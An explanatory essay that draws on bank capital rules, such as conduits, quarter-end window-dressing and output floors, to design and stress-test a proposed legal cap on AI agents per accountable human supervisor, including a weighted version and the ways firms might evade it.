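Before the 2007–2009 crisis, many banks reduced their required capital by moving assets into conduits. A conduit is a separate company that buys assets such as mortgages with money it raises by selling commercial paper, which is debt that falls due within weeks or months. It repays the old paper by selling new paper. Investors bought the paper because a bank had promised to provide the money to repay them if the conduit could not find new buyers.

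Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that commercial banks had used conduits to securitise $1.3 trillion of assets while insuring those assets with explicit guarantees, which the banks structured to reduce their capital requirements. In the United States, banks needed no capital for a guarantee of a conduit's liquidity until 2004, and a tenth of the normal amount afterwards. In theory, such a guarantee covered only temporary difficulty in selling new short-term debt. If a bank needed $80 million of capital for $1 billion of loans on its own books, it needed at most $8 million once a conduit held them under this kind of guarantee.

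In August 2007 investors began refusing to buy new paper, and the guarantees ended up covering much more than a temporary difficulty. Acharya and colleagues reported in the 2010 version of their study that the banks, rather than outside investors, bore most of the losses. The banks had therefore kept the risk while holding a fraction of the capital it would normally have required. Banks with more exposure to conduits also had lower stock returns at the start of the crisis. From 2010, new American accounting rules made banks put most of these conduits back on their balance sheets.

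A firm could do the same with agents. Suppose it moves 100 agents to a contractor, which supplies its own accountable humans, and agrees to pay for any damage the agents do. A rule that counts agents under whoever can stop them would assign all 100 to the contractor. But the contractor's people would have little reason to watch the agents closely, because the firm would pay for any damage. An inspector should therefore ask for guarantees as well as ownership records, and count the agents towards the firm that bears most of the risk. Guarantees are easier to find than secret control, since a contractor would want them in writing.

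Banks with less capital did more to structure their guarantees to avoid capital requirements. Similarly, regulators who cannot inspect every firm for compliance with a limit on AI agents should start with the firms closest to the limit, because a firm that uses a quarter of its allowance gains nothing from hiding agents.

### What happens between reporting dates

Some rules measure a bank only on the last day of a quarter or year. Suppose a bank has Tier 1 capital of $28 million and exposures of $1,000 million, which gives it a leverage ratio of 2.8 per cent. If it does not renew $100 million of short-term lending that ends on the last day of the quarter, it can report 3.1 per cent and lend the money out again a day later.

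Benjamin Munyan measured this behaviour in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, a 2015 working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. A repo is a short loan secured on bonds or other securities. Munyan found that at each quarter-end, banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large part of the American repo market, about a tenth of that market, and came back soon afterwards. That was more than double the $76 billion by which the same market shrank during the 2008 financial crisis. American banks had much less reason to do this because they reported their leverage as an average over the quarter, while many European banks reported it for the final day.

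The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would make a similar correction to the surcharge, an extra capital requirement for the largest banks. They would use averages of daily or monthly values for several measures of a bank's importance to the financial system, to reduce the incentive for "temporary adjustments" at year-end. The surcharge would also rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so a bank just above a threshold would gain less by shrinking for a day.

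Agents are much easier to hide on a reporting date than loans. A bank has to make arrangements with its borrowers and lenders to shrink its balance sheet, but a firm can pause 900 agents at 11 p.m. on 31 December and restart them after midnight. A quarterly return that states the number of agents on the last day would therefore be almost useless.

Averages work less well for a cap on supervision than they do for banks. A firm with two accountable humans and a k of 10 may run 20 units. If it runs 10 units for 80 days and 100 units for 10 days, its average over the quarter is (800 + 1,000) / 90 = 20, so it would comply with a cap on the average even though each person had 50 units to supervise for ten days. The law should therefore apply the cap at every moment, and an inspector should check the highest total in the log.

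A firm at its cap must also hire a whole extra person to add one more agent or unit of computing power, which gives it a strong reason to hide it. If the cap counted supervisors' hours on duty instead of the number of supervisors, the firm could hire someone for a few hours a week.

### The American and European rules in late 2026

Thirteen years after the 2013 comparison, neither the United States nor the European Union applies the full 72.5 per cent floor. The EU has applied its version of the final reforms since January 2025. Its floor began at 50 per cent, is 55 per cent in 2026 and reaches 72.5 per cent in 2030. EY's *Output floor* notes that the floor applies mainly to the whole EU group, not to each company in it. The EU postponed the new rules on trading risks to January 2027, largely because other countries were late.

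The American agencies have proposed ending most use of banks' own models in setting capital requirements, instead of putting a floor under the models' results. The largest banks now calculate their requirements in two ways and have to meet the stricter result. Under the March 2026 proposal, described in the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), they would use a single new framework, and the advanced approaches, which rely on banks' own models of credit risk, would be eliminated. Banks could still model trading risks, and the agencies decided against an output floor for those models, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*.

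These rules are not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finish them shortly, and the Federal Reserve Board has scheduled a vote for 10 December, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

The level of the requirement has changed far more than its structure. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the American rules proposed in 2023 would have raised common equity requirements by an estimated 16 per cent for the banks affected, and that a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9 per cent for the largest. The 2026 proposals, together with recent changes to the leverage ratio and stress tests, are expected to cut requirements by about 4.8 per cent, or $42.1 billion, according to Mondaq. The large banks had lobbied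 hard against the 2023 version. Firms lobbying to raise k would have an easier case than the banks did, because so little evidence supports any particular value.

### A weighted cap on agents

Applied to agents, the banking method gives a weighted cap. Write nᵢ for the number of agents of kind i and wᵢ for their weight. The rule is

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … ≤ k × H.

Suppose a firm has two accountable humans and k is 10 units per human. The weights here are invented:

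| Kind of agent | Number | Weight | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts documents for staff to use | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Buys supplies with the firm's money | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Can change live systems, such as the customer database | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 48 | | 20 |

The firm is at its limit of 10 units per human. But it has 24 agents per human, so an unweighted cap of 10 agents per human would force it to shut down 28 agents, and it would probably start with the harmless ones.

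The weights also make agents with more authority count for more toward the limit. If the firm took write access away from one of the two agents with live access and had it draft documents instead, the firm's total would fall to 15.1 units, and it could add 49 more drafting agents. This would give firms a reason to check whether an agent needs the access it has, which a plain count does not.

They would also have a reason to dispute the weights. If the law let the firm set its own, it could argue that agents with live access deserve a weight of 1 because they have never caused an accident. It could then run ten of them instead of two, but an output floor of 72.5 per cent would allow only three. With three, the standard total is 25 units and the floor is 18.1, within the limit of 20. A fourth would raise the floor to 21.75, which exceeds the limit.

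A floor is less effective at stopping a firm from reclassifying its agents. The firm might describe its six purchasing agents as drafting agents that only write orders, even though a script sends every order to the supplier. Their total would drop from 6 units to 0.6, leaving enough room for one more agent with live access. The weight should therefore depend on what happens to an agent's output before a person sees it.

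If the rule used only weights, the firm could also run 200 drafting agents and nothing else. An unweighted limit of 30 agents per human would prevent this, much as a leverage ratio does for banks. It would cap the firm at 60 agents, however they were classified, and still allow its present 48.

A legislator could defend the weights by converting them into time. If ten units fill a supervisor's hour, each unit gets six minutes. A drafting agent would then get 36 seconds an hour, a purchasing agent six minutes and an agent with live access half an hour. A regulator could check these times with planted requests, as it could when setting k, and change the weights if people missed too many. It might find that drafting agents need far more than 36 seconds, because reading a long contract takes time even though a bad draft does little harm until somebody signs it. Weights based on danger can therefore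 differ from weights based on attention, and the law would have to use the higher of the two or keep two totals.

Adding up weights also fails to account for risks that are linked, in banking as well as for agents. One drought can cause loans to two neighbouring farms to fail, and two agents whose permissions are harmless separately can together publish customers' records. Bank regulators deal with concentrated risks partly by setting separate limits on lending to any one borrower. An equivalent rule for agents would weight a group that can exchange data according to everything the group can do.

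### Where the comparison fails

Capital pays for losses after a mistake, whoever made it. The American agencies call it "loss-absorbing" in the OCC's *Agencies Request Comment on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). A supervisor's attention can prevent a mistake but doesn't cover the loss from one. If an agent with live access destroys records worth $50 million, the firm's two accountable humans cannot cover the damage, however carefully they watched. A real capital requirement, under which a firm set aside money in proportion to the harm its agents could do, would protect victims better. It could operate alongside a limit on agents per accountable human, which is meant to prevent harm.

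Bad loans also shrink a bank's capital, which automatically reduces how much it may lend. The number of accountable humans stays the same after an accident, so a law would have to add a penalty. For example, if a person missed a serious fault, the law could halve for a year the number of units she may answer for.

A sound bank can raise capital within days by selling shares, and each new dollar is worth as much as the last. Human attention cannot be expanded in the same way, because each person's hours are limited and a new supervisor needs time to learn what the agents do. A new supervisor may also be less capable than a colleague, but the rule counts each of them as one person.

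Regulators can measure capital much better than attention, but even a capital ratio can be misleading. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had a common equity ratio of about 12 per cent, well above its minimum. The rules let it leave out of that ratio about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its entire equity. When it tried to raise capital in March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day and the bank failed. Similarly, a firm could report enough accountable humans even if all of them were exhausted.

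Banks are also much easier to supervise than the firms that would run agents. A bank needs a licence to open, and the authorities can withdraw it. The United States has fewer than 4,500 insured banks, compared with about six million firms that have employees, and examiners work permanently on the largest banks. Even so, small banks can qualify to be examined only once every 18 months, and in September 2026 regulators raised the asset limit for this from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to 证券时报's *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026), a Chinese account of Bowman's testimony. A firm could start and finish thousands of projects with agents in 18 months.

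Silicon Valley Bank failed despite close supervision. 证券时报 reports that an independent review blamed the division of authority between the Federal Reserve Board and its regional banks for weakening supervision. Bowman has responded by making individual supervisors clearly accountable for decisions that committees used to make.
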